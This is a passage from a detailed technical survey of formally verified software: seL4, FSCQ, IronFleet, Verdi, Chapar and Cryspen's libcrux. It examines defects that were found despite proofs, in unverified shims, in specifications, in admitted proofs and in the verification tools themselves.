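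The assumption about devices leaves a lot to users. Many network and storage devices write to memory without going through the processor. Some machines have a unit that limits which addresses a device can reach, but none of the verified configurations accounts for it. A faulty driver could therefore make such a device overwrite the kernel, even though the driver runs as an ordinary program.

### Defects found since 2009

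According to the seL4 Foundation, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since the 2009 proof, despite more than 15 years of testing and use. The foundation also reports small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the assumptions about compilers and hardware. This is the project's own count, so it is weaker evidence than the independent tests of CompCert, but the release notes describe enough individual defects to show how the project counts them.

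Several of the worst defects were in configurations without a proof. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) lists a null-pointer crash in the multicore version for Arm with hypervisor mode. Its *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes a crash on x86, present since version 4.0.0, in code that keeps track of virtual processors. Its *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a more serious error on x86. A malicious guest system working with the program that managed it could make the kernel jump to an address of their choice and run their code with full privileges.

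Version 16.0.0 also fixed a crash that affected verified configurations, including the one for 32-bit Arm with the most complete set of proofs. A cache keeps copies of recently used memory close to the processor, and a program can ask the kernel to perform cache maintenance on a page. The kernel didn't check whether the page was still accessible. A program could make a page inaccessible by removing the table that gave its address, keep its capability for the page, and then ask for cache maintenance. The processor would raise a fault while running the kernel, and the whole system would crash.

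The theorem implies that the kernel never crashes, but it assumes that cache operations have no effect on the kernel's behaviour. The 2009 paper had warned that this was true only if the kernel used them correctly, and had suggested writing the conditions for correct use as assertions that the team would then have to prove. An assertion that the page was accessible would probably have exposed the missing check. The seL4 Foundation describes cache maintenance as a verification assumption, so the crash doesn't contradict its claim about verified code. However, any program with the right capabilities could still have crashed a system running the verified kernel.

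The same release fixed another defect in verified configurations for Arm. When the kernel switched between some privileged programs, it failed to save and restore the PAR_EL1 register, so one program could overwrite a value that another was about to read. Here too, the proof assumed that the low-level switching code was correct.

Version 13.0.0 of seL4 fixed a defect on Arm. When the kernel cleared a page of memory, the zeros could stay in a cache without reaching main memory, so a program that bypassed the cache could still read the old contents. The seL4 Foundation wrote that this "breaks functional correctness in the sense that" a cleared page might not look clear. This is consistent with the Foundation's claim of no functional-correctness defects only if the count excludes failures of the proof's assumptions. The practical risk was low, because systems built on seL4 already avoid reusing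 memory across security boundaries.

The most likely candidate for an error inside the proved properties is a defect fixed in seL4 14.0.0. The program that manages a guest system could write to the guest's timer registers, but the kernel sometimes restored the old values afterward. Two people found this independently while working on the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm, a configuration that already had a functional-correctness proof. The seL4 Foundation's release notes leave unclear whether the specification allowed this behaviour or the error was in the low-level operations that the proof assumes to be correct. In either case, trying to prove a new property exposed a problem that the earlier proof had not ruled out.

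The seL4 project still uses tests, and some of them target the specification instead of the code by checking whether kernel calls do what the developers intended. Developers have also started to examine the unproved parts more closely. For version 17.0.0, released later in 2026, they audited code in verified configurations that the proofs do not cover. The seL4 Foundation credits the AI company Anthropic with reporting some of the issues fixed in that release.

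### Leaks through timing

Suppose one program knows a secret bit and isn't allowed to communicate with another program on the same processor. If the bit is 1, the first program reads enough memory to fill the cache, and if the bit is 0, it does nothing. The second program measures how long it takes to read its own data. A slow read means the first program pushed the data out of the cache, so the bit was 1. This is a timing channel, and it works even though neither program can read or change the other's memory.

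A specification that describes only what each call does can't forbid this leak, because it has nothing to say about how long a call takes. Adding a confidentiality theorem isn't enough either. Such theorems generally compare two runs of the system. Writing s ≈ t when states s and t look the same to a particular program, the requirement is, in simplified form:

*If s ≈ t, and the two runs differ only in another program's secrets, then s′ ≈ t′ after the next step.*

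The result depends on what "look the same" includes. If the model has no clock or cache, two states can look the same even though a program on a real machine could tell them apart by timing a read. The seL4 Foundation states that its proof covers channels through the kernel's stored data but not timing channels. Under the rule used for binary search, this omission is a specification error, because fixing it would add a requirement that programs can't learn secrets from timing. The foundation presents it as an assumption about the hardware model. It is both, since nobody can state the requirement until the model includes time.

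Spectre and Meltdown made the gap much more serious. In the example above, the program with the secret is designed to help leak it. Spectre can cause a program that wasn't designed to leak anything to leave traces of its secrets in the cache. With Meltdown, a program tries to read kernel memory. Affected processors briefly use the value before they block the access, and this leaves traces in the cache that the program can detect by timing.

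The 2009 team proved that the kernel's memory is mapped in every program's address space. This simplified the kernel and was safe as long as the processor kept programs from reading that memory, a protection that Meltdown bypasses. The usual defence against Meltdown is to hide most of the kernel's memory while ordinary programs run. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 releases*, version 9.0.0 introduced mitigations for both attacks on x86. Both attacks broke the isolation that people expected from the theorems, although the theorems remained true.

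Heiser and other researchers on the project have since worked on time protection, in which the kernel gives each domain its own part of the shared caches, clears hardware state that it can't divide, and makes each switch between domains take a fixed time. This requires hardware that lets the kernel clear or divide everything that affects timing, and many processors don't allow that. The project's confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, completed in 2026, relies on the published assumptions, so it does not cover timing channels.

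### FSCQ and the crash test

A file system has to handle a power loss partway through an operation. Moving a file, for example, may require several writes to the disk, and a crash between them could leave the file in both places or neither. FSCQ, which MIT researchers presented in 2015, came with a Coq proof that it recovers correctly from such crashes.

FSCQ's specification describes what must be true before and after each operation, and also what the disk may contain if the machine stops at any point in between. To meet this extra condition, FSCQ first writes planned changes to a log. After a crash, the recovery program completes the changes if the log contains a full set and discards them if it doesn't. The proof assumes that the disk behaves as modelled, an assumption that also matters for verified servers that keep copies of data on several machines.

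In 2018 Jayashree Mohan and colleagues tested FSCQ and ordinary Linux file systems with a method called bounded crash testing. They generated short sequences of file operations, simulated a crash after a program had asked the file system to save its data, and checked whether the saved data was still there after recovery. They limited the length of the sequences to keep the number of tests manageable, and chose this limit because many known crash bugs needed only a few operations.

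The tests exposed a bug that made FSCQ lose data. The cause was an optimisation in the shim layer, the unproved code that connects the verified file system's Haskell code with C. The theorem about the proved code remained true, but a user could still lose data that FSCQ had reported as saved.

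## IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several machines that exchange messages over a network. Many services keep copies of their data on several machines so that they can keep running when one fails. The machines have to agree on the data even though any of them may crash and the network may lose, delay, reorder or duplicate messages. The rules by which they agree, called a protocol, are hard to implement correctly.

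In 2015 and 2016, three research teams published distributed systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet from Microsoft Research, Verdi from the University of Washington and Chapar from MIT. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined all three and found 16 bugs, none in a protocol. Xi Wang, who worked on the study, had also helped build Verdi.

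### What the three teams proved

IronFleet and Verdi run identical copies of a program on several servers. The servers use a protocol to agree on one order for the clients' requests, and each executes them in that order, so the copies stay the same. Both teams set out to prove linearizability, which means clients see the results they would get from a single server handling one request at a time.

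Chapar stores values under keys and guarantees a weaker property called causal consistency. If one write may have influenced another, nobody should see the later write without the earlier one. For example, if Alice uploads a photo and then posts an announcement, anyone who reads the announcement must be able to see the photo. Servers can guarantee this without waiting for each other, so they can keep answering requests when the network between them fails.

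| System | Protocol | What the team set out to prove | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | MultiPaxos | Linearizability, and that the servers eventually respond | 34,000 lines of Dafny and C# |
| Verdi | Raft | Linearizability | 54,000 lines of Coq and OCaml |
| Chapar | Two published algorithms | Causal consistency of the servers and of client programs | 20,000 lines of Coq and OCaml |

Linearizability and causal consistency are safety properties, which only forbid wrong actions, so a server that never answers satisfies them. *IronFleet* also proves liveness, which means that the system eventually does something useful, but *Verdi* and *Chapar* do not attempt this.

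The three proofs also differ in how much of the system they cover. IronFleet's proof extends to the bytes of each network packet and allows for packets that the network drops, reorders or duplicates. Verdi's developers wrote and verified their program in Coq, which translated it into OCaml, an ordinary programming language. Unverified OCaml code connected the translated program to the network and the disk. Course slides from the University of Washington describe this code as a "thin, unverified shim" and list it among the things users must trust. Chapar has a similar structure.

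### How the researchers searched

Fonseca and colleagues read the code, specifications and documentation of each system, listed the assumptions they found, and tested whether those assumptions held. They also wrote a fuzzer, a tool that disturbs a program's surroundings to provoke failures. It intercepted the servers' calls to the operating system and imitated faults that a real operating system may produce by duplicating and reordering packets, cutting disk writes short and returning spurious errors.

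When the researchers found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also checked for bugs that others had found in unverified systems, including an unverified version of Raft. The work took more than eight months. They looked specifically for protocol errors, but not for bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the provers.

| Location | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
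|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The paper's text mentions four bugs in verification tools, but its table and the researchers' slides show three. Only three gives a total of 16.

Five of the 11 shim bugs involved communication, three the disk, and three limits on memory or packet size. Nine could crash or hang a server. Verdi, for example, saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Verdi also used spaces and line breaks to separate commands without checking whether a client's data contained them, so a client could hide a second command inside the first.

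One bug that the study counts as a shim bug was in code generated from the verified program. When a server had fallen behind, a function called itself once for each request the server had missed. After about 500,000 missed requests, the function ran out of stack memory and crashed the leading server. The proof did not cover memory use, so it relied on the false assumption that the function would not run out, like the leftpad proofs' assumption that the output fits in memory.

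The researchers found no shim bugs in IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components. IronFleet's team had proved that every message fits in a packet, whereas two of Verdi's bugs came from messages that were too large. Extending a proof to cover more of the code can evidently prevent such errors.

### A duplicated packet in Chapar

Chapar's servers sent each other updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. Each update carried a record of the earlier updates it depended on, and a server applied it only after applying those. Fonseca and colleagues constructed a case in which this check was not enough:

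1. Client A writes "NA" under the name `key`, then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and writes "Reply" under the name `key-effect`.
3. Client C's server receives these three updates and applies them in order.
4. The network delivers a second copy of the "NA" update. The server has already applied everything this update depends on, so it applies the update again and overwrites "Request".
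5. Client C reads "Reply" under `key-effect` but "NA" under `key`.

Client C therefore sees the reply but not the request that prompted it, which causal consistency forbids. The theorem remains true because the algorithm assumes a reliable network and the proof assumes that the network delivers no message twice. Chapar's developers replied that the guarantee holds if the network has the properties in their model. They suggested several repairs, including replacing UDP.

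This bug could count as either an error in unproved code or a false assumption. A developer could fix it by making the shim discard duplicates, or by changing the algorithm and proving it correct for a network that duplicates packets. Neither fix would change the specification, because it already forbids what client C saw.

The same assumption caused a second bug. If the network lost a single packet, the receiving server never got the update it carried. The server then held back every later update that depended on the missing one, so its clients kept reading old data.

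### A requirement missing from IronFleet's specification

Suppose a client asks a server to add one to a counter. The server does so, but the network loses its reply. The client can't tell whether the request or the reply went missing, so it sends the request again. If the server executes both copies, the counter goes up by two.

Systems of this kind usually number each client's requests and ignore any number they have already handled, so that each request takes effect exactly once. IronFleet's servers did this correctly, but their specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to disable the check for duplicates, and the changed program still passed verification.

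IronFleet's developers confirmed this but did not consider it a bug. They said that linearizability, as they understood it, does not include exactly-once execution, and that they had known the specification left it out. A program running on top of IronFleet could also filter duplicates itself. The developers added a comment to the source code to make the omission clear.

Fonseca and colleagues still count it as a bug, because application developers generally expect this guarantee and their programs would give wrong results without it. They say they did not at first notice that the specification lacked it.

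Both groups agree on what the formula requires but disagree about what it should require, and further proof can't settle that. The leftpad proofs raised the same problem with the word "length". IronFleet's developers have a fair point, because a specification may leave a task to another layer if its users know it does so. But before the comment, users could have learned this only by reading the formal specification closely. The omission didn't harm the published servers, but a developer could have broken the duplicate check in a later version without any warning from the verifier.

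### An assertion that could not fail

Chapar's team also checked client programs. They used a model checker, a tool that explores the possible orders of events and reports any that make an assertion false. One of the programs they checked was the photo example, which in outline reads:

```
post := get(Post)
if post = "Uploaded":
    photo := get(Photo)
    assert post is not empty
```

The program reaches the assertion only when `post` is "Uploaded", so `post` can't be empty and the assertion can't fail. The assertion should have tested `photo`. No other assertion checked whether Bob could read the announcement without seeing the photo, so the program would have passed model checking even if he could.

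This is a clear specification error, and Chapar's developers agreed to apply the correction. Lesani, Bell and Chlipala, who built Chapar, had stated the right condition in their paper, so the team knew what it wanted and made the mistake when writing the condition as code.

### A prover crash reported as success

IronFleet's developers used NuBuild to verify and compile their program. NuBuild ran Dafny on each source file and read Dafny's output. Dafny relied on Z3, an automatic prover. If Z3 crashed, Dafny printed a summary with an error count, then a message that the prover had died. The count included only errors that Z3 had found, so it could be zero even after a crash.

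NuBuild looked for the summary first and stopped reading once it found it, so it treated the crash as a success and compiled the program. In this state it would accept any program, including one that asserted a falsehood.

Fonseca and colleagues discovered this because the published version of IronFleet contained a 64-bit copy of Z3 with 32-bit libraries, so Z3 failed whenever it started. Z3 could also fail occasionally, such as when a machine ran out of memory. NuBuild could divide its work among many machines, so one such failure could easily go unnoticed. The developers fixed the bug by making NuBuild look for the crash message first. The remaining tool bug caused Dafny to report that files were verified after a user had interrupted the verification.

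Both false reports came from errors in how other programs ran the prover or read its output, not from faulty logical reasoning, so a small, trustworthy proof kernel would not have prevented them. Fonseca and colleagues recommend regularly giving the whole set of tools something that should fail and checking that it does. This simple test detects the NuBuild bug.

### Protocol bugs in unverified systems

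To find out which parts of ordinary distributed systems go wrong, Fonseca and colleagues sampled bug reports for four unverified systems: LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. They took confirmed reports from March 2015 to March 2016, leaving out minor bugs and bugs that did not affect correct operation. Twelve of the remaining bugs were in protocols, with eight in Cassandra and at least one in each of the other systems.

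The researchers warn against comparing this figure directly with the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems. Large teams built the unverified systems, which have many more features and users. The researchers also searched the verified systems for new bugs themselves, but relied on other people's reports for the unverified ones.

Protocols are hard to implement even for experienced teams, yet more than eight months of targeted searching found no mistakes in how three verified systems implemented them. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of MIT lecture notes, states more cautiously that the verified parts had no bugs as far as the researchers could discover. Similarly, years of random testing found no bugs in the proved middle stages of CompCert.

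However, protocol bugs made up only about 2 per cent of the sample. Of about 550 bugs, the researchers attributed 230 to storage on individual machines and 160 to management tools. (The rows of their table add up to 549, but the table gives 555.) The verified systems had few or none of these features. Their developers had verified the protocols, which are the hardest part to reason about but not the part with the most reported bugs. A protocol error may do more damage than a fault in a management tool, though, so these counts don't measure the benefit of verification.

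Errors in the core logic of such systems are still common. *Specula* (2026) describes a tool that builds formal models of existing code and searches them for errors. The tool found 249 bugs in 48 concurrent and distributed systems, 207 of them new. The researchers had reported 89 to developers, who had confirmed 68, so some of the bugs still lack outside confirmation.

The 2017 study covers only three research prototypes and 16 bugs, and nobody knows how many bugs it missed, so its proportions may not be typical of verified software. The method probably also favoured shim bugs, because a fuzzer can make a faulty shim crash, but a missing requirement doesn't cause a crash. In *IronSpec* (2024), Goldweber, Yu and colleagues looked for specification errors and found ten across six verified systems.

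### Why proved code needs two matching errors

Fonseca and colleagues explain the absence of protocol bugs by redundancy. In ordinary software, one programming mistake is enough to cause a failure. Proved code can violate a property that its developers set out to prove only if two things go wrong:

- The program contains an error.
- The specification or the proof tool contains an error that hides the one in the program.

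An error in a specification causes a failure only if the program has a matching error. IronFleet's specification allowed servers to execute a request twice, but this did no harm because the program never did so. That gap would not have hidden a different mistake, such as giving two clients different orders of events. In shim code, however, a single error can be enough to cause a failure.

The argument is strongest when errors in the program and the specification are independent. IronFleet's programmers knew about duplicate requests and handled them even though the specification didn't require it. In the leftpad proofs, by contrast, the program and the specification used the same notion of length, so one misunderstanding caused errors in both. The protection from programmers' own knowledge could also weaken if an optimiser produced the behaviour, because it might exploit whatever the specification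 allows.

Similar errors have occurred in software already in use. Goldweber and colleagues cite a verified smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, belonging to the company Notional Finance. In January 2022 the company found a flaw that could have let an attacker spend the same money twice. The proof had succeeded anyway because part of the specification was vacuous, meaning it was true whatever the program did. People had also reviewed the contract by hand and missed the flaw.

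### Negative testing

The seven-line change to IronFleet is an example of negative testing. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that makes such changes automatically. It picks random places in the code and changes part of a condition, prevents an update to a data structure, or removes a statement. If the damaged program still passes verification, the specification may be missing a requirement.

The researchers tried the tool on three IronFleet functions. It needed an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to produce a version that no longer filtered duplicates but still passed verification. This shows that the method can work, but they already knew about the gap and chose which functions to change. An unguided search would take longer, partly because IronFleet describes its behaviour at two levels and the tool has to make matching changes in both.

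Bugrara (2019), in *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification*, independently used the same idea on a shared-wallet smart contract, which makes a payment or another call only if three different owners have signed the request. Bugrara wrote a seven-rule specification, proved that the contract met it, and then made 32 faulty versions to check whether the prover would reject each one.

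One faulty version made the requested call twice. The prover rejected it because the specification requires exactly one call, the kind of requirement IronFleet's specification lacked. Another version no longer checked that the signatures came from different owners, and the prover rejected that too.

Some other results are weaker. In one faulty version, which changed the data that the owners sign, the prover proved one rule but ran out of time on the other six. Bugrara counted this version as caught because the prover had run for three hours, whereas each rule had taken less than an hour on the correct contract. But a timeout doesn't show that the specification forbids the fault. The specification also left out several important matters, such as how the contract sets up its list of owners, and the 32 tests could not show that the prover would catch errors there.

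Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) applied the method on a much larger scale in *MutDafny*. Their tool made 118,458 altered versions of 794 Dafny programs. On average, a program's specification caught 82 per cent of the alterations that gave a clear result, but 30,459 altered programs passed verification.

Many of these survivors did not point to a weak specification, because some alterations don't change what a program does. One person spent eight hours examining 284 survivors from 24 files. Of these, 157 behaved exactly like the original program, 77 exposed weak specifications, and 50 were inconclusive. The 77 came from five programs. One was supposed to return every element that two lists have in common, but its specification only required each returned element to be in both lists, so an empty list always satisfied it.

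Like an attempted proof, negative testing can't reveal a requirement that is missing from both the program and the specification.

### Proving properties of a specification

Developers can also test a specification by proving what follows from it. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with one for a simple counter and proved that a single request could leave the counter at any value. Nobody would want this behavior, so the proof exposed the missing exactly-once requirement without any change to the program.

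Goldweber and colleagues turned this idea into a general method. They illustrate it with a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in ascending order. A tester picks a wrong answer, such as [42, 500] for the input [42, 1, 500], and tries to prove that the specification forbids it. When that fails, the tester proves that the specification allows the answer, which confirms that the specification is too weak. It should also require the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times.

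Their tools also alter specifications instead of programs. They make a requirement slightly stricter and run the original proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the program does something that the specification doesn't demand, and a person has to decide whether the specification should demand it. Altering specifications helps because they are shorter than programs and because the tools can automatically discard changes that only weaken a requirement. Of 61 altered specifications for which the proof still succeeded, 13 were false alarms.

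Goldweber and colleagues found their ten errors with these methods and a simple check for outputs that a specification does not constrain. The developers of the six systems confirmed all ten. One of Goldweber's coauthors, Manos Kapritsos, had also worked on IronFleet.

Several of the errors would have allowed useless programs to pass verification. The specification of an Amazon Web Services encryption library allowed a program to return a single zero byte whatever the user asked it to encrypt. For two operations, the specification of daisy-nfsd, a verified file server, would have accepted a program that always returned an error. Its developers already knew about this gap. MIT's lecture notes mention a related one in the file system FSCQ, whose specification did not define which error codes to return.

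The most complicated case was QBFT, a protocol that lets servers agree on the next block of a blockchain even when an attacker controls some of them. Its developers had proved that honest servers never end up with conflicting blockchains, but Goldweber and colleagues found three errors in the specification. Two were in the proof's model of what an attacker can do. The model wrongly stopped attackers from forwarding certain signatures they had received, and it wrongly let them use honest servers' signatures they had never received. The third error was an incomplete description of how servers create new blocks, which allowed even an honest server to send a full set of signatures that it had not collected.

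These errors cancelled each other out, so the proof succeeded. When the researchers corrected only the restriction on forwarding signatures, the proof failed, and they constructed a case in which the model violated the safety property.

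## libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library

The errors in QBFT's specification remained after its proof was completed. A completed proof would have exposed the errors in the specification of libcrux, a cryptographic library, but by default the library's build system accepted the proof without checking it.

The company Cryspen develops libcrux in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rules out most memory errors. The library's best-known component implements ML-KEM, formerly called Kyber, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network. The receiver publishes a public key, the sender uses it to encrypt a random message, and both derive the secret key from that message. Researchers expect ML-KEM to withstand quantum computers, and Cryspen's *Verified ML-KEM (Kyber) in Rust* describes it as the first post-quantum method of its kind standardized by NIST, the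 US standards institute. The standard, FIPS 203, gives each step as an explicit formula, so people can compare code with it, as they can compare CompCert with the C standard. libcrux also implements ML-DSA, a digital signature method that NIST published as FIPS 204.

### From Rust to F*

Some of libcrux comes from HACL*, an older library written and verified in F*, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that HACL* has 245,000 lines of verified F* code, and that Firefox and Linux use the C and assembly code generated from it. Cryspen translates the HACL* code into Rust.

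For ML-KEM and ML-DSA, Cryspen's programmers write the Rust code directly. In his 2025 OpenSSL Conference slides, *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, the company's chief research scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, said that projects that verified C and assembly had spent 90 per cent of their time proving that the code used memory safely. He gave this as a reason for using a mainstream language.

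A tool called hax connects the Rust code to F*. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* describes how it works:

1. A programmer attaches a postcondition to a Rust function, for example that its result equals the value of a function in the specification.
2. hax takes the Rust compiler's internal representation of the function and rewrites it in 35 phases. These replace changeable variables, references and loops with plain mathematical functions.
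3. F* works out what must be true for the function to meet its postcondition without crashing. Each ordinary addition, for instance, requires a proof that the sum fits in its integer type.
4. Z3, the automatic prover that IronFleet also used, tries to prove each of these conditions.

The specification is a separate set of F* files that restate FIPS 203 as mathematical functions. Cryspen's staff wrote these files by hand, so they could have made mistakes in copying the standard. In *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM*, Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues (2024) explain how they used hax and F* to prove the code correct. They also report that their development method helped them find a timing bug in several other Kyber implementations.

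### Thirteen reported vulnerabilities

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, another Cryspen library. Nine were in unverified code and at least four in the verified specifications and proofs. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Its author, Nadim Kobeissi, has a commercial interest because he runs Symbolic Software, a firm that audits cryptographic code and publishes its own libraries. The firm's *hpke-ng* (2026) announces a library that competes directly with hpke-rs. Its posts about Cryspen are hostile, but they quote the code in question, so readers can check most of the technical claims.

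The errors in unverified code resemble the shim bugs in Verdi and FSCQ. GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) describes one that affected Arm machines without a particular processor instruction. An unverified replacement for the instruction passed the wrong arguments, so libcrux produced incorrect shared secrets and invalid signatures. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) describes another, in which a verified decryption function correctly reported a malformed message but the unverified code around it crashed.

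Two of the errors were checks that could never fail, like the assertion in Chapar's photo example. hpke-rs numbered its messages with a 32-bit counter, which silently returned to 0 after about 4.3 billion messages. Reusing a number can let an attacker read messages. The code checked for overflow by comparing the counter with a limit that no 32-bit number can reach.

The other check was for ML-DSA signatures, which a program must reject if they contain a number that is too large. According to Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026), in the smallest version of ML-DSA every number must be below 130,994 in size, but libcrux doubled one constant and used a limit of 262,066. The signature format can't hold a number larger than 131,072, so libcrux never rejected a signature for this reason. A dishonest signer could produce signatures that libcrux accepted and other programs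 rejected.

### A wrong rounding constant

ML-KEM calculates with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328. To shorten a message, the sender compresses each number to d bits, and the receiver decompresses it to a value close to the original. FIPS 203 defines the decompressed value of x as 3329x / 2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number. Whole-number division always rounds down, so a program has to add half the divisor first:

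Decompress(x) = ⌊(3329x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. The specification in libcrux used a different constant:

Decompress(x) = ⌊(3329x + 1664) / 2^d⌋

Half of 3,329, rounded down, is 1,664. This is the right constant for compression, which divides by 3,329, and Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) suggests that the author of the specification used it for both. When d and x are both 1, the standard gives (3329 + 1) / 2 = 1665. The specification gives (3329 + 1664) / 2 = 2496.5, which rounds down to 2496. The results for some other inputs are:

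| d | x | Standard | libcrux specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 832 |
| 1 | 1 | 1665 | 2496 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 104 |
| 4 | 1 | 208 | 312 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The error was only in the specification, where it had been since Bhargavan created the file in August 2024. The Rust code that users ran correctly added 2^(d−1), as do the C reference implementation and an independent JavaScript library by Miller (2024).

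Symbolic Software slightly overstates the error by claiming that the two formulas disagree on every input for all five values of d that ML-KEM uses. The claim is true when d is 1, 4, 5 or 10. When d is 11, the two constants differ by only 640 and the divisor is 2,048, so the formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs.

One obvious check of the specification would have missed the mistake. A careful developer might test the two definitions by proving that decompressing x and then compressing the result gives x again, but the wrong formula passes this test for every d up to 11. When d is 1, the wrong formula decompresses 0 to 832 and 1 to 2496. Compression then turns y into ⌊(2y + 1664) / 3329⌋, with a result of 2 counting as 0. For y = 832 the fraction is 3328/3329, which rounds down to 0, and for y = 2496 it is 6656/3329, which rounds down to 1. Both answers are correct, but adding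 1 to either value of y would flip the bit.

ML-KEM adds small random errors to hide the message, and the standard's values of 0 and 1665 leave the most room for them. A program that followed the specification would have garbled its messages, so running the specification as a program, as Campbell did with CompCert's definition of C, would probably have exposed the mistake. Checking that 0 decompresses to 0 would probably have exposed it too.

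### Other errors in the specifications and proofs

The same specification left out a step in encryption. To multiply polynomials faster, ML-KEM first converts them to another form with a relative of the Fourier transform. It must then apply the inverse transform to the product before adding it to ordinary polynomials. Encryption needs this in two places, but the specification applied the inverse transform in only one. In the other, it added polynomials in different forms, which gives a meaningless result. The Rust code performed the step, and an English comment next to it described it correctly, but the function's formal postcondition repeated the specification's mistake.

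Another error was in a lemma, a small theorem used to prove a larger one. A developer had added it in March 2025 to replace an admitted step, which is a step assumed without proof. The lemma was about a function that unpacks 12-bit numbers, but it stated that each number fits in one bit. The developer had apparently copied the lemma for one-bit numbers and not changed the bound. The larger theorem stated the correct bound of 12 bits, so the error was in the proof and not in the specification.

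The remaining error was in a model of Intel processor instructions that the ML-DSA proofs used. The model defined the product of x and y as x times x. The actual processor multiplies correctly, so signatures were unaffected. The error was a false assumption about the machine, like the errors in CompCert's processor models.

Symbolic Software concludes that proofs built on this model would accept any code, right or wrong, but its own account of the error supports a weaker conclusion. In the model, Z3 had no access to the faulty definition. It worked only from unproved statements about multiplication, which describe ordinary multiplication correctly, so a proof that used only those statements would still be sound. But a later proof might also use the definition, which contradicts the statements, and anything can be proved from a contradiction.

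### Proofs admitted by default

A full check should have caught all of the ML-KEM errors. To accept the false lemma, F* would have had to prove that 4,095 fits in one bit. But the build system classed the file containing the lemma as slow to verify, and by default it ran F* on slow files with proof checking turned off. Symbolic Software searched the whole repository and found no automated run that turned the full check on. For the two specification errors, the proof connecting the encryption code with the specification was in a file listed as admitted, which means that F* accepts its proofs without checking them.

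Admitting slow proofs is reasonable during development, since a full check can delay every small change. But a build with admitted proofs succeeds just like a build with checked ones. NuBuild also reported success without a proof because of a bug, whereas F* accepted the admitted proofs because its users had instructed it to.

Cryspen's documentation didn't make the difference clear. Its status table marked correctness as "yes" for both files with admitted proofs. A comment at the top of one of them gave its status as "lax", F*'s term for accepting proofs unchecked. In early February 2026, Cryspen's *ML-KEM*, the README for this part of the library, listed serialization (the packing and unpacking of numbers) and the high-level algorithms as formally verified. Users could have learned the truth from the build files, but few people choosing a cryptographic library would read those.

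Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. The developers of the two libraries differed in how systematically they documented what they had proved and in whether their automated builds ran the proofs.

### What a completed proof would have shown

The ML-KEM code and its specification gave different results, so an attempt to prove the code correct would have failed, as in seL4's verification. Cryspen's developers could then have consulted FIPS 203 to see which of the two was wrong. Symbolic Software is therefore mistaken in arguing that even finished proofs would only have shown the code to be correct against the wrong definition.

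A completed proof would have helped because programmers had written correct code independently of the faulty formula. Fonseca and colleagues describe this kind of redundancy. A developer might still have changed the code to match the faulty specification, but tests with published inputs and outputs would then have failed.

This protection has limits. Bhargavan reports that HACL*'s developers twice found errors in their specifications and had to change the code as well as the proofs. The code had presumably matched the wrong specification, so the proofs had succeeded without revealing the errors.

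Apple had a more encouraging experience verifying the same two algorithms, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, for corecrypto, a library on more than 2.5 billion active devices. According to Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026), the work exposed a missing step in an early version of the ML-DSA code. The omission could have caused incorrect output in rare cases, and conventional tests would probably have missed it. Apple fixed the code before deploying it. This is the company's own account, but it has published the proofs and tools so that outsiders can examine them.

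Finished proofs can also prevent mistakes that programmers make in ordinary cryptographic code. A program that implements ML-KEM must compare a received message with a recalculated one, byte by byte. The preprint *Incomplete Ciphertext Comparison in ML-KEM* (Das, 2026) examines an error in the wolfSSL library, which compared only 1,536 of the 1,568 bytes on some processors. Das argues that attackers could use such errors to recover the secret key. An attempt to prove that the code compared every byte would have failed.

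### Cryspen's answer

Bhargavan published his post on 12 February 2026, when Symbolic Software had reported errors only in unverified code. He writes that verified software can still have bugs, and that over a decade he has repeatedly seen them in wrappers and platform-specific code, while large verified components stayed free of them. He thinks manual review and testing are as essential for verified libraries as for any others. In his view, the benefit of proofs is that reviewers can concentrate on the unverified code.

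He sets out what Cryspen claims for libcrux:

- **Verified:** Many of the core modules of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but not all of the library. The proofs cover runtime safety, which means that the code doesn't crash, and functional correctness against a mathematical specification.
- **Trusted:** The unverified code, the system libraries, the Rust compiler, hax and F*. The trusted code includes the functions that give access to special processor instructions.
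- **Not guaranteed:** That the compiled program leaks nothing through timing or other side channels. The developers write the source code to avoid such leaks, but a compiler can reintroduce them.

He also points out that libcrux is a pre-release library and asks people to contact the company before relying on it. He acknowledges two recent bugs in unverified code and takes personal responsibility for the one on Arm machines. He does not mention the message counter in hpke-rs in the post.

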